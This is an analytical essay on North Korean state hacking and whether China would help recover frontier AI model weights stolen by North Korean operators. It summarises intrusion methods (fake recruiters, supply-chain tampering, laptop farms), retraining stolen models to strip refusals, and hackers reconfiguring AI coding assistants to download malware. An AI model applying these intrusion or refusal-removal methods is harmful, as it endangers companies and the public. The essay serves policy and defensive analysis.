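# North Korean state hackers as a test of great-power common ground on AI theft

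## North Korean hackers, AI model weights and the idea of a shared threat

The government of North Korea (officially the DPRK) employs hackers who steal cryptocurrency, military technology and company secrets abroad. The proceeds help pay for the nuclear and missile programmes that led the United Nations to impose sanctions on the country. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, a group of eleven governments that tracks breaches of the sanctions, found in *The DPRK's Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025) that North Koreans relied heavily on Chinese internet infrastructure, banks and middlemen to launder stolen cryptocurrency and to do remote IT work under false names.

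Suppose one of these hacking groups breaks into an American AI company and copies the weights of a frontier model, the numbers that make one of the world's most capable AI systems work. Some of the operators are in Shenyang, a Chinese city where North Korean IT teams already work, and the files pass through a rented server nearby. Would Beijing act if Washington asked it to detain the operators, seize the machines and press Pyongyang to give up its copy?

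The possibility that North Korean hackers could steal AI model weights tests a common assumption in AI diplomacy, that the major powers all want to keep the most dangerous models from "rogue actors", whatever else divides them. American and Chinese officials have held talks on AI, and an agreement between them might well start from that assumption. No North Korean theft of frontier weights has come to light, so the evidence has to come from what China, and to a lesser degree Russia, did when North Koreans stole other things and laundered the money, and from what patrons have done when a partner state spread nuclear technology.

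### What a thief gets with a model's weights

A model such as the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude consists mostly of a long list of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts them a little at a time until the model's outputs are good. In a 2024 report on protecting weights from theft, the American research organisation RAND describes them as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities, and counts as "frontier" any model that matches or exceeds the most advanced ones of its time. Producing the weights is expensive because it takes chips, data and researchers' time, but copying them costs almost nothing. Anyone with a copy and enough suitable hardware can run the model without its developer.

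Nobody can recall a stolen copy of a model's weights, and the developer cannot switch it off. The thief can duplicate it on disks in other countries within hours, and no inspector could show that every copy was gone. The stolen copy also lacks the filters and monitoring that run on the developer's servers, and whoever holds it can retrain the model to drop the refusals its developer taught it.

Stolen money is easier to recover than stolen weights, at least in part. Thieves took about 6.36 billion dollars from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026. According to *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto*, an analysis by TRM Labs, a company that traces such funds, the issuers of dollar-pegged tokens and the security council of one blockchain network froze nearly 2.7 billion of it. The attacker still holds 2.4 billion in assets that have no issuer to freeze them. Stolen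 weights also have no issuer that can cancel them. A government can limit the damage only by reaching the people, disks and servers involved before the copies spread. The cooperation of the country where the operators are based is therefore more valuable than in a theft of money, and that country has much less time to decide whether to help.

Stealing a model's weights differs from using the model through its public service. An ordinary user sends a request to the company's servers, where the model runs, and receives only the answer. The company can log and screen requests and close the user's account. OpenAI has described Korean-language operators who used its models in this way to debug scripts that extract saved passwords from web browsers and to draft phishing messages.

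Even a break-in may not give intruders a model's weights. Recorded Future's *Lazarus Doesn't Need AGI*, an opinion piece from a threat-intelligence company, recounts how outsiders in 2026 gained access to Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had released only to selected partners. They guessed its network address from Anthropic's naming habits and got in through a person employed by an outside contractor. They were then able to use the model, but they did not obtain its weights.

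Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. A hacker who runs one of these open-weight models on a private machine avoids the logs and the screening as completely as one who runs a stolen model.

### The bureau and its hacking groups

Most North Korean hacking comes from one agency, the Reconnaissance General Bureau, the country's main foreign intelligence service. It dates from 2009, according to the security firm Kudelski Security. In 2025 it became the Reconnaissance Information General Bureau. Daily NK, a news outlet with sources inside the country, described the change as a merger of satellite, cyber, signals and human intelligence. Grey Dynamics' *North Korean Intel Reorg* traces the new name to a statement by Pak Jong Chon, a vice-chairman of the ruling party's Central Military Commission. Foreign governments and companies mostly still use the old name.

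The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team counts at least seven hacking groups inside the bureau. The table lists the most relevant ones, plus one group from a separate ministry.

| Group | Parent unit | Main work | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|
| TraderTraitor | 110 Research Institute | Large cryptocurrency thefts | Jade Sleet, UNC4899 |
| CryptoCore | 110 Research Institute | Cryptocurrency theft | Sapphire Sleet, Alluring Pisces |
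| Citrine Sleet | 110 Research Institute | Fake cryptocurrency trading software that carries malware | AppleJeus, Gleaming Pisces |
| Temp.Hermit | 110 Research Institute | Attacks through software suppliers; earlier, the Sony Pictures hack (2014) and the WannaCry outbreak (2017) | |
| Kimsuky | 63 Research Center | Spying on officials, journalists and policy researchers | APT43 |
| Andariel | Office 970 | Theft of defence, aerospace and nuclear technology; ransomware | Onyx Sleet, Silent Chollima, APT45 |
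| APT37 | Ministry of State Security | Spying on defectors and the South Korean government | Scarcruft |

The last column is long because outsiders cannot see how the hackers are organised. A security company sees only traces of break-ins, such as malware, rented servers and working habits. It groups incidents with similar traces and names each group under its own system. Microsoft gives every North Korean group a name containing "Sleet", and Palo Alto Networks uses "Pisces". Companies with different customers see different incidents, so they group them differently. Google Cloud has also documented tools and targets shared among the groups. Analysts long tracked APT38 as a single bank-robbing group, but it now looks to the monitoring team like two, TraderTraitor and CryptoCore.

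"Lazarus" is the least precise name. Public reporting often uses it for North Korean hackers in general, as the security firm Mandiant notes, while the monitoring team reserves it for the four groups under the 110 Research Institute. "Lazarus" in a headline may therefore mean little more than "North Korea".

North Korea also places IT workers in remote jobs at foreign companies under false or borrowed identities. They send most of their pay home and answer to several ministries and party offices as well as to the bureau. They have become harder to distinguish from the hackers. The monitoring team found that some IT workers carried out thefts themselves and shared methods with the hacking groups.

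The sums are very large for a poor country. TRM Labs estimates that North Korea has stolen about 12.8 billion dollars in cryptocurrency across 100 incidents since 2017, including 7.4 billion in 2026. It attributes 85 per cent of all cryptocurrency stolen by hackers worldwide that year to North Korea, up from 7 per cent in 2020. Five thefts make up 9.1 billion of the total, and without the Binance theft the 2026 figure would be about one billion. *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that another tracing firm, Chainalysis, puts the losses at more than 13 billion for 2021 to 2026 alone. This higher total over a shorter period suggests that the two firms blame North Korea for different sets of thefts or value the coins differently, so both figures are best read as estimates. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team estimates that IT workers brought in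 a further 350 to 800 million dollars in 2024.

### The rogue-actor argument and why North Korea is a hard case for it

"Rogue actor" is a loose term in AI policy that covers terrorists, criminals and sometimes outlaw states. The argument for cooperating against such actors starts with two rival powers that each want the strongest AI and don't trust each other's promises. A third party with a model that could help it build a pathogen or shut down a power grid might hurt either of them, and keeping the model from that party would not weaken either rival relative to the other. Both therefore have a reason to cooperate on this, and each can expect the other to keep its word because doing so is in the other's interest.

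The shared-threat argument works best when the third party has no allies. A terrorist cell without state backing fits well, since no great power loses anything when police arrest its members. It is less clear how far the argument extends to other groups.

North Korea's hackers are government employees acting under orders. One of the governments behind the monitoring team judges that the country's leader, Kim Jong Un, probably has a direct line to the operational units for major operations. Asking China to arrest the hackers therefore means asking it to act against a neighbouring government, which is a partner of both China and Russia, on the basis of an American finding about who did the hacking. Acting would have a political downside for Beijing or Moscow that it would not have in the case of the terrorist cell, so it cannot automatically be assumed that cooperation requires little sacrifice.

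On paper, however, UN sanctions already require China to do part of what Washington would be asking for in the Shenyang case. The Security Council, where China and Russia both hold vetoes, put the Reconnaissance General Bureau on its sanctions list in March 2016. Every UN member must freeze the bureau's assets and expel anyone who works for it. But expulsion means repatriation, so if China followed the resolution to the letter, it would send the operators home to Pyongyang, possibly with everything they had learned. Washington would want them questioned and their disks taken into custody, which goes well beyond what the resolution requires.

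North Korea is therefore an informative but uneven test. If China would act against a partner on its own border, the shared interest is strong enough to cover almost any thief. If it would not, the argument might still hold for terrorists and ordinary criminals, and a treaty against them could still be useful, but it would leave out North Korea, which has the best record of theft.

Recorded Future complains that the AI policy debate is so fixed on the contest between the United States and China that it overlooks North Korea, which the company calls the one state whose foreign earnings come from hacking. That description is overstated, since North Korea also earns money from arms sales and labour abroad, but the company is right that discussion of AI policy seldom considers the country. It adds that the monitoring team does not yet treat access to advanced AI as a sanctions matter.

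### What the evidence shows about North Korean interest in weights

North Korean hackers use AI. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team reports that TraderTraitor and CryptoCore have both obtained ChatGPT accounts, and that TraderTraitor acquired accounts for the Chinese service DeepSeek in 2025. It is less clear how much AI has added to the thefts. Constantin (2026), in *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft*, reports that security experts believe the hackers use AI to research targets and deceive people. But when the Binance money began to move through a new wallet every 25 seconds, Tom Robinson of the tracing firm Elliptic told reporters that ordinary automation under human supervision was a more likely explanation than an AI agent.

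Among North Korean hacking groups, Kimsuky has come closest to showing an interest in model weights themselves. In August 2026 the South Korean security firm Genians reported that the group had set up software for running AI models on its own machines. Asharq Al-Awsat's *North Korean Hacking Group Builds AI Tools for Cyberattacks, Report Says* (2026) names the programs as Ollama, GPT4All and Msty, all freely available, along with a tool that lets a model search a private collection of documents. A spy agency could use this setup to question a model about stolen files without showing them to a foreign company. The Next Web's *North Korea's hackers are building their own AI tools* stresses the same motive, since commercial chatbots log what users do and screen for abuse. Genians found no sign that Kimsuky had trained its own model, according to the security site CyberExperts. So the group values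 a model that outsiders can't monitor and has met that need with weights that developers gave away, though a stolen frontier model would offer the same privacy with more capability.

There are hints of a more organised effort. Daily NK's *N. Korea ramps up cyber offensive* reports that in early 2025 Kim ordered a new "Research Center 227" inside the bureau to focus on AI-powered hacking. The story rests on one unnamed source. The monitoring team repeats it, citing a member government as well as Daily NK, but mentions only "advanced cyber hacking technologies", not AI.

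The IT worker and fake recruiter schemes have also involved AI companies. Mandiant's analysts, in work for the monitoring team, list AI among the sectors that North Korean IT workers targeted in Europe in 2024. *We've got a live one* (2026), a news feature on the scheme, mentions bogus job-application sites that posed as American AI firms, including Anthropic, and infected real applicants' computers. The FBI and its foreign partners blame a North Korean group called WaterPlum for a similar fraud, which infected at least 30,000 devices and took $10.71 million in cryptocurrency, according to IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns US IT Workers as North Korean Hackers 'WaterPlum' Use AI* (2026). These cases are at least as consistent with attempts to earn salaries and steal cryptocurrency as with attempts to steal model files.

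No government or security firm has publicly accused North Korea of stealing a frontier model's weights, or of trying to. Andariel already steals missile and nuclear technology to order, and model weights would be another foreign technology that the country cannot buy. That suggests a motive, but it is only an inference from past thefts. The lack of accusations is also weak evidence that no theft has happened, because stolen weights are harder to notice than stolen cryptocurrency. An exchange knows within minutes that its coins are gone, while an AI company still has its weights after a thief has copied them.

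## Three views on whether China would act

If North Korean hackers stole a frontier model's weights, Beijing might conclude that a reckless neighbour with powerful AI endangers China too, and move against the hackers. It might treat the theft as an American company's loss and do nothing. Or it might take a few quiet steps in exchange for something it wants from Washington.

Each view has serious defenders, but hardly any of them have written about North Korea and stolen AI weights together. The view that China would act comes mainly from American writers on AI strategy. The case for the other two comes from Korea specialists who write about sanctions and nuclear weapons, and their arguments may not apply to AI.

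### What China has promised North Korea

China fought on North Korea's side in the Korean War of 1950 to 1953, and the two countries signed a mutual defence treaty on 11 July 1961. The treaty is China's only formal security commitment, according to *The China-North Korea Relationship*, a background paper from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. The two governments renewed it in 2021 for another twenty years, and neither has ever invoked it.

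Under Article 2, if an armed attack draws one partner into a state of war, the other must "immediately render military and other assistance by all means at its disposal". The legal scholars Ku and Mirasola (2017) point out in *As the U.S. Considers a North Korea Strike* that this is a stronger promise than the United States has made to South Korea. Some Chinese scholars have argued that North Korea's nuclear weapons release China from the obligation, and others that only a land invasion would trigger it. Ku and Mirasola consider both readings strained. They also cite a report that Chinese officials tried and failed to persuade Pyongyang to drop Article 2, which suggests that Beijing considers the promise binding and would prefer to be free of it.

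China has left itself some room not to defend North Korea, however. The Diplomat's *China and North Korea Have a Mutual Defense Treaty* (2017) discusses an editorial in Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, that said China would stay neutral if North Korea fired missiles that threatened American soil and the United States retaliated.

China's defence treaty with North Korea would not stop Chinese police from detaining North Korean hackers in Shenyang, because an arrest is not an armed attack. But if the United States responded to the theft with force, such as a missile strike on a North Korean data centre, China would have to join a war, break its word to its only treaty ally, or argue that the theft was itself the first attack. China therefore has a reason to settle the matter before the United States uses force.

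### What Beijing wants on the peninsula

Analysts mostly agree on the order of China's aims. CFR puts stability first, meaning that the Kim government does not collapse and no war breaks out. North Korea also gives China a buffer against South Korea, where about 28,500 American troops are based. China says it favours removing North Korea's nuclear weapons, but this is a lower priority. It regards the goal as out of reach for now and ignores American requests to use its leverage.

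China has sometimes pressured North Korea. When North Korea first tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, China called the test "flagrant and brazen" and backed UN sanctions. It supported further sanctions up to 2017, then vetoed new ones in 2022.

China's priority on stability could lead it either to take stolen weights away from North Korea or to leave the matter alone. A North Korean attack with a powerful model could start a war, but pressing Kim hard to give the model up could cause trouble on the border.

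### Relations in 2025 and 2026

China would be acting against a government it has spent more than a year winning back. Relations deteriorated after 2022, which Asia Society's *Asia ASAP* links to Pyongyang's growing reliance on Moscow. *Xi Jinping in Pyongyang* (Pietrewicz and Przychodniak, 2026) dates the recovery from September 2025, when Kim attended a military parade in Beijing. Xi visited Pyongyang in June 2026, his first visit in seven years, and a new bridge across the border river opened in October. On 1 December Kim was in Beijing on a state visit. *North Korea draws closer to China as Russia ties deepen* (Bahk, 2026) describes it as the first by a North Korean leader since 1982.

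In the December talks, Xi promised that China's "firm support" for Kim's leadership would not change, according to *Xi holds talks with Kim* (2026), an account by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. The FBI had blamed North Korea for the record Binance theft only a month earlier, but the account doesn't mention hacking, or nuclear weapons either.

The friendship is still wary. North Korean media left out Xi's June proposal for military exchanges, according to Rachel Minyoung Lee in 38 North's *Xi Jinping's Visit to Pyongyang* (2026), a set of comments by Stimson Center specialists. North Korea also depends heavily on China, which accounted for 98 per cent of its official trade in 2025, according to ABC News' *What to know about North Korean leader Kim's summit* (2026). Yun Sun, who directs Stimson's China programme, told reporters that the "real test" is whether China now expands economic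 cooperation, much of which UN sanctions restrict. Kim therefore wants economic cooperation that only Beijing can supply in quantity and that Beijing could withhold.

China has been repairing relations with Washington over the same months. Xi met US President Donald Trump in Washington in September 2026 and again in Shenzhen in November. Russia's president joined them in Shenzhen for what Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) calls a symbolic declaration. A quarrel over stolen weights would put both recoveries at risk, whichever side Beijing took.

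### The case that China would act

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the fullest argument for a shared interest. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit; Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI. They define rogue actors as "terrorist groups and small pariah states", a definition that fits North Korea.

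Hendrycks and colleagues expect the great powers to hold one another back by threatening to sabotage any AI project that looks like a bid for dominance. Such threats only work on governments that weigh the consequences. Rogue actors are less predictable, so the powers have to limit their access to dangerous resources, including advanced chips and model weights. China would have reason to help because it could be attacked itself, and because a reckless newcomer could upset its balance with the United States.

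Their main evidence is that rivals have cooperated before. They write that the United States worked with the Soviet Union and China on nuclear, chemical and biological arms "not from altruism but from self-preservation". After the Soviet collapse, an American programme helped contain the danger from unsecured uranium and chemical weapons in Russia.

In the Shenyang case, the argument would be roughly that a model very good at finding software flaws could help North Korean hackers break into banks or power grids. Chinese banks and grids have flaws too, and Beijing could not be sure that its partner would never attack them. Even an attack aimed only at the United States could bring American retaliation close to China's border and force Beijing to make the choice that Article 2 was meant to settle in advance. It would also draw America's allies closer together. Michael Cunningham, another of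 the Stimson specialists, writes in 38 North that Beijing already fears North Korea's ties with Russia are strengthening defence coordination among the United States, Japan and South Korea.

Chinese officials do use some of the language of shared danger. According to China's account of the September summit, reported in *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026), Xi told Trump that the two sides could jointly prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI. But that statement is too general to commit Beijing to anything on North Korea. The Chinese scholars who thought that North Korea's nuclear weapons released China from the 1961 treaty came closer, since they treated Pyongyang's behaviour as a reason for China to owe it less. But they were writing about a war, and China would have to do much more to arrest North Korea's agents than to refuse to fight for it.

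The definition in *Superintelligence Strategy* includes small states, but Hendrycks and colleagues focus mostly on terrorists in their proposals for weights. The international agreement they suggest would stop developers from publishing models with the skills of an expert virologist, but it would do little about a government that steals a model and keeps it secret. They also want companies to secure weights against well-funded terrorist groups, and regard security against the most capable states as implausible. North Korea's capabilities fall somewhere between those of such groups and those of the most capable states.

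The nuclear comparison is also weaker for North Korea than for terrorists. Hendrycks and colleagues credit the Nonproliferation Treaty with uniting the powers to keep nuclear material from terrorists, but its central purpose was to stop more states from getting the bomb, and North Korea still got it. China objected and backed sanctions but remained North Korea's main trading partner. The precedent supports the claim that Beijing shares the worry, but it gives less reason to think Beijing would do whatever is needed to remove the threat.

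### The case that China would look away

A sceptic can cite those same nuclear weapons as evidence that China wouldn't act. They are more obviously dangerous to China than a file of model weights, yet Beijing tolerates them. Leif-Eric Easley, a professor at Ewha Womans University in Seoul, told Bahk that neither Russia nor China has much interest in making Kim negotiate over his nuclear arsenal. If China won't press North Korea over nuclear weapons, it seems unlikely to do so over software that an American company failed to protect.

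In 38 North, J. James Kim, who heads Stimson's Korea programme, says he does not think China and North Korea are fully aligned, but he expects their common interest in preventing American influence in the region to override their differences in a crisis. A demand from Washington for arrests on Chinese soil could easily become such a crisis. *Xi's visit to Pyongyang did not revive denuclearisation diplomacy*, published in The Interpreter by Australia's Lowy Institute, goes further, arguing that the West can no longer expect Beijing to be an honest broker with Pyongyang.

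China is also the victim's competitor. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, agrees that both powers want to avoid a catastrophe. But she told ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that aggressive joint action is very difficult because each values AI for global competition. Relations between the two AI industries are already hostile. SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026) reports that the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, made that threat in July 2026. Chinese officials might not feel much sympathy for an American developer whose best model was stolen, and they might hope to get a copy of it.

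The idea that China would get a copy of the stolen weights is the most speculative part of this case. North Korea might share them in return for fuel or machinery, or Chinese intelligence might take them from a server inside China. But Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that American companies can keep their weights from a determined superpower. If they are right, China might not need North Korea's help, and a second-hand copy would be less useful to it.

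The argument about the buffer is also weaker than it looks. Beijing wants the North Korean state to survive, but arresting a dozen hackers would not bring it down. It survived years of sanctions that China voted for. The greater risk to China is that an insulted Kim would turn back towards Moscow just after Beijing had drawn him closer. Asia Society points out that Kim gains by not depending too much on either patron. But Cunningham argues that Russia cannot replace China as North Korea's main economic partner, so Beijing would be risking some influence over Kim, but probably not the alliance.

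### The case that China would act quietly, at a price

Defenders of the third view think Beijing would rather not choose. They think it would do part of what Washington asked without saying so, and would expect something in return.

Hong Min of the Korea Institute for National Unification finds support for this in Xi's reference in December to safeguarding the two countries' "respective" strategic interests. In comments quoted by Bahk, Hong reads the phrase as an understanding that each side will leave the other's interests alone so long as the region stays stable. Under that understanding, Pyongyang may deal with Moscow, and Beijing may manage its own relations with Washington. This is a lot to draw from one adjective in an official statement, but it fits Cunningham's judgement that Beijing mainly wants to preserve the relationship and the leverage that comes with it. China benefits from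 that leverage partly because it can offer to use it.

The usual precedent is the 2016 Chinese police investigation of Dandong Hongxiang, a Chinese trading company on the North Korean border. It followed American prosecutors raising the company's dealings with North Korea.

Police in Shenyang could act quietly by cancelling the operators' visas, cutting off their internet connection and putting them on a train home. Beijing could call this an immigration matter without endorsing the FBI's account of the hack. The Cipher Brief notes that coverage of the June summit mentioned more exchanges on law enforcement, so Chinese and North Korean officials may already have suitable contacts. Quiet action would spare Kim public embarrassment and still give Washington some result.

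Such steps take time to negotiate, and delay is a bigger problem with stolen model weights than with stolen money. If China closes a broker in March instead of January, the thieves launder more money in between, but the closure still hurts them. After two months of bargaining over weights, there might be nothing left in Shenyang worth seizing, and expelled operators could take a copy home.

This view is also hard to disprove, since almost any response between full cooperation and flat refusal seems to confirm it. To be useful, it has to make a narrower prediction. If it is right, Chinese enforcement should rise when Washington offers or threatens more, and fall when the pressure stops.

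### Weighing the costs

The three cases disagree about four quantities. China acts if

H + W > T + V

where H is the harm that Beijing expects from the theft, W is what Washington offers or threatens, T is the damage to China's tie with Pyongyang, and V is the value of a copy to China. H should include only the harm that acting can still prevent. If North Korea already has ten copies at home, arrests in Shenyang will not remove the danger, however great it is.

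Nobody can measure these things, but made-up scores show how they interact. Suppose first that the hackers steal an ordinary model, which writes and reasons well but is not much better at hacking than models anyone can download. Then suppose they steal a cyber-capable model, which can find unknown flaws in widely used software and write code to exploit them.

| Stolen model | H | W | T | V | H + W | T + V | Does China act? |
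|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 5 | No |
| Cyber-capable, every copy still in Shenyang | 8 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 12 | 9 | Yes |
| Cyber-capable, copies already in Pyongyang | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 9 | No |

With the ordinary model, China has little to fear and little to gain, so its decision depends on its friendship with Kim. Washington could change the result by raising its offer from 2 to more than 4, but it might not think the model is worth that much.

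Beijing fears the cyber-capable model more but would also like to have it, so a more dangerous model does not always make China more likely to act. If Chinese officials were confident that North Korea would never use the model against them, they might put H at 4 instead of 8, and the second row would come out at 8 against 9. People could agree on everything else in that row and still disagree about whether China would act.

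The third row changes only the location of the copies. Washington would now have to raise its offer from 4 to more than 7 to get its way, and it would receive much less in return, because the model would already be out of reach.

The formula assumes that China gives up its chance of a copy by acting, but if Chinese police seize the disks, they can copy the weights before handing anything over. V then becomes a reason to act. Washington would have kept the model from North Korea by letting China have it. American officials might accept that for a model useful mainly to terrorists, but probably not for one that could find flaws in American military networks.

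Quietly expelling the operators as visa offenders might do only 1 in damage to the friendship and leave China's chance of getting a copy unchanged. The 2 that Washington is offering would then be enough, even in the ordinary case. Because such steps would require China to give up so little, partial cooperation is easy to imagine but might achieve little.

### Where the views part

The disagreement comes down to a handful of questions, some of which have evidence behind them.

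- How capable is the stolen model? If it adds little to what North Korea can download for free, even people who believe in a shared threat should not expect China to risk much over it.
- What would North Korea use it for? Beijing has put up with large thefts of cryptocurrency for years. It might react differently to attacks on power grids, which could start a war.
- Could anyone still get the copies back? If not, China would be punishing a partner for something that it could no longer undo.
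- How have China and other patrons behaved before? Believers in a shared interest can cite the sanctions that China supported in 2017. Sceptics can reply that great powers tolerated Pakistan's nuclear programme when they needed Pakistan.
- Does Beijing think that it could be a victim? Evidence that North Korean hackers steal from Chinese companies, or that their malware does damage in China, would raise H without any effort from Washington.
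- What have the two governments put in writing? In September 2026 they agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for "incidents". The sentences from each government that ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes do not mention theft or third countries. Bessent, who outlined the dialogue in November, warned that the two countries' interests "will not always coincide", as ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reports.

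## How North Koreans get inside companies, and whether they could reach AI weights

The Shenyang case assumes that North Korean hackers could get into a leading AI company and steal its best model. They have broken into many other companies, usually by tricking an employee who already had access or by getting one of their own people hired. Either method could work on an AI company, but model weights are harder to steal than cryptocurrency.

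### Deceiving an employee: Bybit and Binance

Many break-ins start with a message from a fake recruiter. The hackers tailor each approach to one person, and even people well versed in cybersecurity can fall for it, according to the FBI's *North Korea Aggressively Targeting Crypto Industry with Well-Disguised Social Engineering Attacks* (2024).

The hackers may deceive someone at a supplier rather than at the company they steal from. In 2024 TraderTraitor stole about 48.2 billion yen from the Japanese exchange DMM Bitcoin, according to a joint *Alert* from Japan's National Police Agency, the FBI and DC3 (a cybercrime centre in the US Defense Department). A fake recruiter had sent a coding test to an employee of Ginco, which supplied DMM's wallet software. The hackers then used that employee's access to alter a genuine transfer request.

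The theft from Bybit, an exchange in Dubai, followed a similar pattern in February 2025. Bybit kept much of its ether, a cryptocurrency, in a wallet that required several people to approve each payment. They did this through a web page run by a supplier called Safe. Early that month the hackers infected a Safe developer's computer and used the developer's access to change the page's code. The change affected only Bybit. On 21 February the signers approved what looked like a routine transfer between the company's own wallets, which gave the thieves control of the wallet. Within minutes the hackers restored the original code. Investigators working for Bybit and Safe traced the tampering to Safe and found no sign of a break-in at Bybit. The FBI blamed TraderTraitor five days after the theft and put the loss at about 1.5 billion dollars, according to the South China Morning Post's *FBI says North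 Korea stole US$1.5 billion from crypto exchange ByBit*.

The Binance theft of 29 October 2026 was about four times as large. Martin (2026) reported the next day, in *Binance hit by record $6.3 billion crypto hack, scrambles to freeze funds*, that the exchange first suspected a single engineer's laptop. In a longer account on 3 November, Binance said the hackers had spent five months working their way through several employees.

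In June an engineer on the team that looks after Binance's wallets searched for a popular AI coding tool and downloaded a tampered copy. A person familiar with the case told Reuters that the hackers had used an advertisement to place their copy above the real tool in search results (*Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack*, The Korea Times, 2026). Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials, but by then the hackers had learned who else worked on the wallets.

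In September they turned to a second engineer, who was looking for a new job. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes several rounds of interviews for a job at an invented company, including a video call with its supposed chief executive. The engineer then downloaded a coding test that contained malware. Binance's security software missed the malware, and the hackers removed traces of the infection. On 20 October they used the engineer's computer and an internal AI tool to take over the machines of two wallet developers. Nine days later, on one developer's computer, they used the other's credentials to run a script against the service that signs Binance's transfers.

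Most of the money left in about 20 minutes, according to TRM Labs, but the last unauthorised transfer came nearly four hours after the first. Binance could suspend ordinary withdrawals, but it had no procedure for revoking the permissions the hackers had given themselves and had to write one during the attack.

This account comes from the victim, which has an interest in describing its attacker as sophisticated. Binance has hired an outside firm to check the findings. Greig reported that its chief executive, Richard Teng, said the attackers destroyed their tools and traces as they went. Some details may therefore change again. The FBI and the US Secret Service blame TraderTraitor, and North Korea denies it.

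Binance's security team stopped 57 other attempts by suspected North Koreans in 2026, according to *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026). These included fake job offers, compromised browser extensions and malicious video-conferencing tools. A company that blocks nearly all such attempts can still lose billions of dollars to one that succeeds.

### Getting hired

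The IT worker scheme starts with a job application. The applicant, usually a trained programmer in China or Russia, borrows, buys or steals the identity of someone who could legally do the job. A company that hires the applicant posts a laptop to an address in its own country. A paid helper there plugs it in and installs software that lets the worker control it from abroad, so the company sees an employee logging in from, say, Arizona. A home or office full of these laptops is called a laptop farm. The helper often receives the salary too, takes a cut and passes on the rest. American officials say the North Korean government keeps up to 90 per cent of what the workers earn.

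Christina Chapman, who ran a laptop farm at her home in Arizona, was sentenced to eight and a half years in prison in July 2025. Prosecutors said she had helped North Koreans get jobs at 309 American companies and that the scheme had brought in more than $17 million. A month earlier, the US Department of Justice had announced searches of 29 known or suspected laptop farms in 16 states.

The scheme doubled in volume in 2025 despite the arrests, according to figures from the security firm CrowdStrike in Fortune (2026). In September 2026, seven agencies from the United States, Japan, Australia and Germany published an advisory on the workers and on WaterPlum, the group behind the fake-recruiter fraud. It describes the first laptop farm that Japanese police had broken up, whose operator sent several hundred million yen abroad. *North Korean hackers infect thousands of devices across 100 countries*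 (Greig, 2026) reports that the police learned applicants had used AI in job interviews to swap their faces on video and to read out answers with a Japanese accent.

The advisory also connects the two routes into companies. WaterPlum and the IT workers used some of the same internet addresses, and North Koreans used identity documents stolen from the fraud's victims to apply for jobs. The agencies place WaterPlum and several of the worker schemes under the ruling party's Munitions Industry Department, separate from the intelligence bureau that runs TraderTraitor. An American company might therefore face two North Korean organisations at once, with one trying to infect its employees' computers while the other tries to get workers hired.

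Most of the workers do the job and collect the pay. A minority do more damage, sometimes after the company discovers them or argues with them about money. In one case in the advisory, a worker extorted a company over payment and published its proprietary source code. In another, a worker hired to maintain a website defaced it and knocked it offline.

CrowdStrike (2026) found that Famous Chollima, its name for the group behind the North Korean worker scheme, accounted for 47 per cent of state-sponsored "hands-on-keyboard" operations against technology companies in the year to March 2026. In these operations, a person types commands live instead of leaving the work to malware. The group's share of all hands-on operations against these companies was smaller, because criminals without state backing carried out 65 per cent of them. If both percentages count the same kind of incident, its share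 was at most 0.47 × 0.35, or about 16 per cent. CrowdStrike also attributes more than 58 per cent of state-sponsored "targeted intrusions" in the sector to China. Since 58 and 47 add up to more than 100, the two figures must measure different things.

A sixth of live operations is still a lot for one poor country. But in many of these operations, a fake employee is just doing the job they were hired for, so the figure better indicates how often North Koreans get into companies than how often they steal technology.

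### Attempts on AI companies

The clearest data theft from a company in the AI business was at a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. The Department of Justice says someone abroad used one of the laptop farms to access the company's files in early 2024 and took technical data, some of it export-controlled. Prosecutors described military technology and did not mention model weights.

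North Korean malware has also run inside OpenAI, though the hackers apparently weren't targeting the company. In March 2026, hackers tampered with Axios, a free software component that developers download about 100 million times a week. CrowdStrike blames a North Korean group it calls Stardust Chollima. OpenAI disclosed in April that an automated system that prepares its Mac apps had downloaded and run the tampered version. The company replaced the certificate that proves its Mac apps are genuine, and said it had found no evidence that the hackers had reached user data or its intellectual property. The system was far removed from the model weights, but the incident shows that North Koreans can get code running at a frontier developer by tampering with outside software that the developer uses.

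AI coding tools, which AI companies use heavily, offer another way in. Bureau of AI's *Suspected North Korean hackers rigged victims' Anthropic Claude Code* (2026) summarises a Google report on suspected North Koreans who got into cryptocurrency companies and changed the settings of the companies' coding assistants so that the assistants downloaded malware. These tools can often read and run code with their user's permissions. Binance's account of its own theft also includes an internal AI tool.

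WaterPlum's fake recruiters could also reach an AI company, though more slowly. They keep their access to an applicant's computer, hoping the applicant will later get a job at another technology firm and bring the infection along. For example, a machine learning engineer whose computer was infected during a fake interview could join an AI lab months later.

### From one transaction to a terabyte

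In both of the big cryptocurrency thefts, the hackers got a legitimate system to approve a payment. Bybit's signers approved the transfer. Binance's signing service approved one for a malicious script, and Binance said in its first statement that it had found no evidence that the secret keys to its wallets had leaked. The exchanges could not cancel the payments once a blockchain had accepted them, so the hackers needed only brief control of the right system, and it did not matter much that everyone noticed afterwards.

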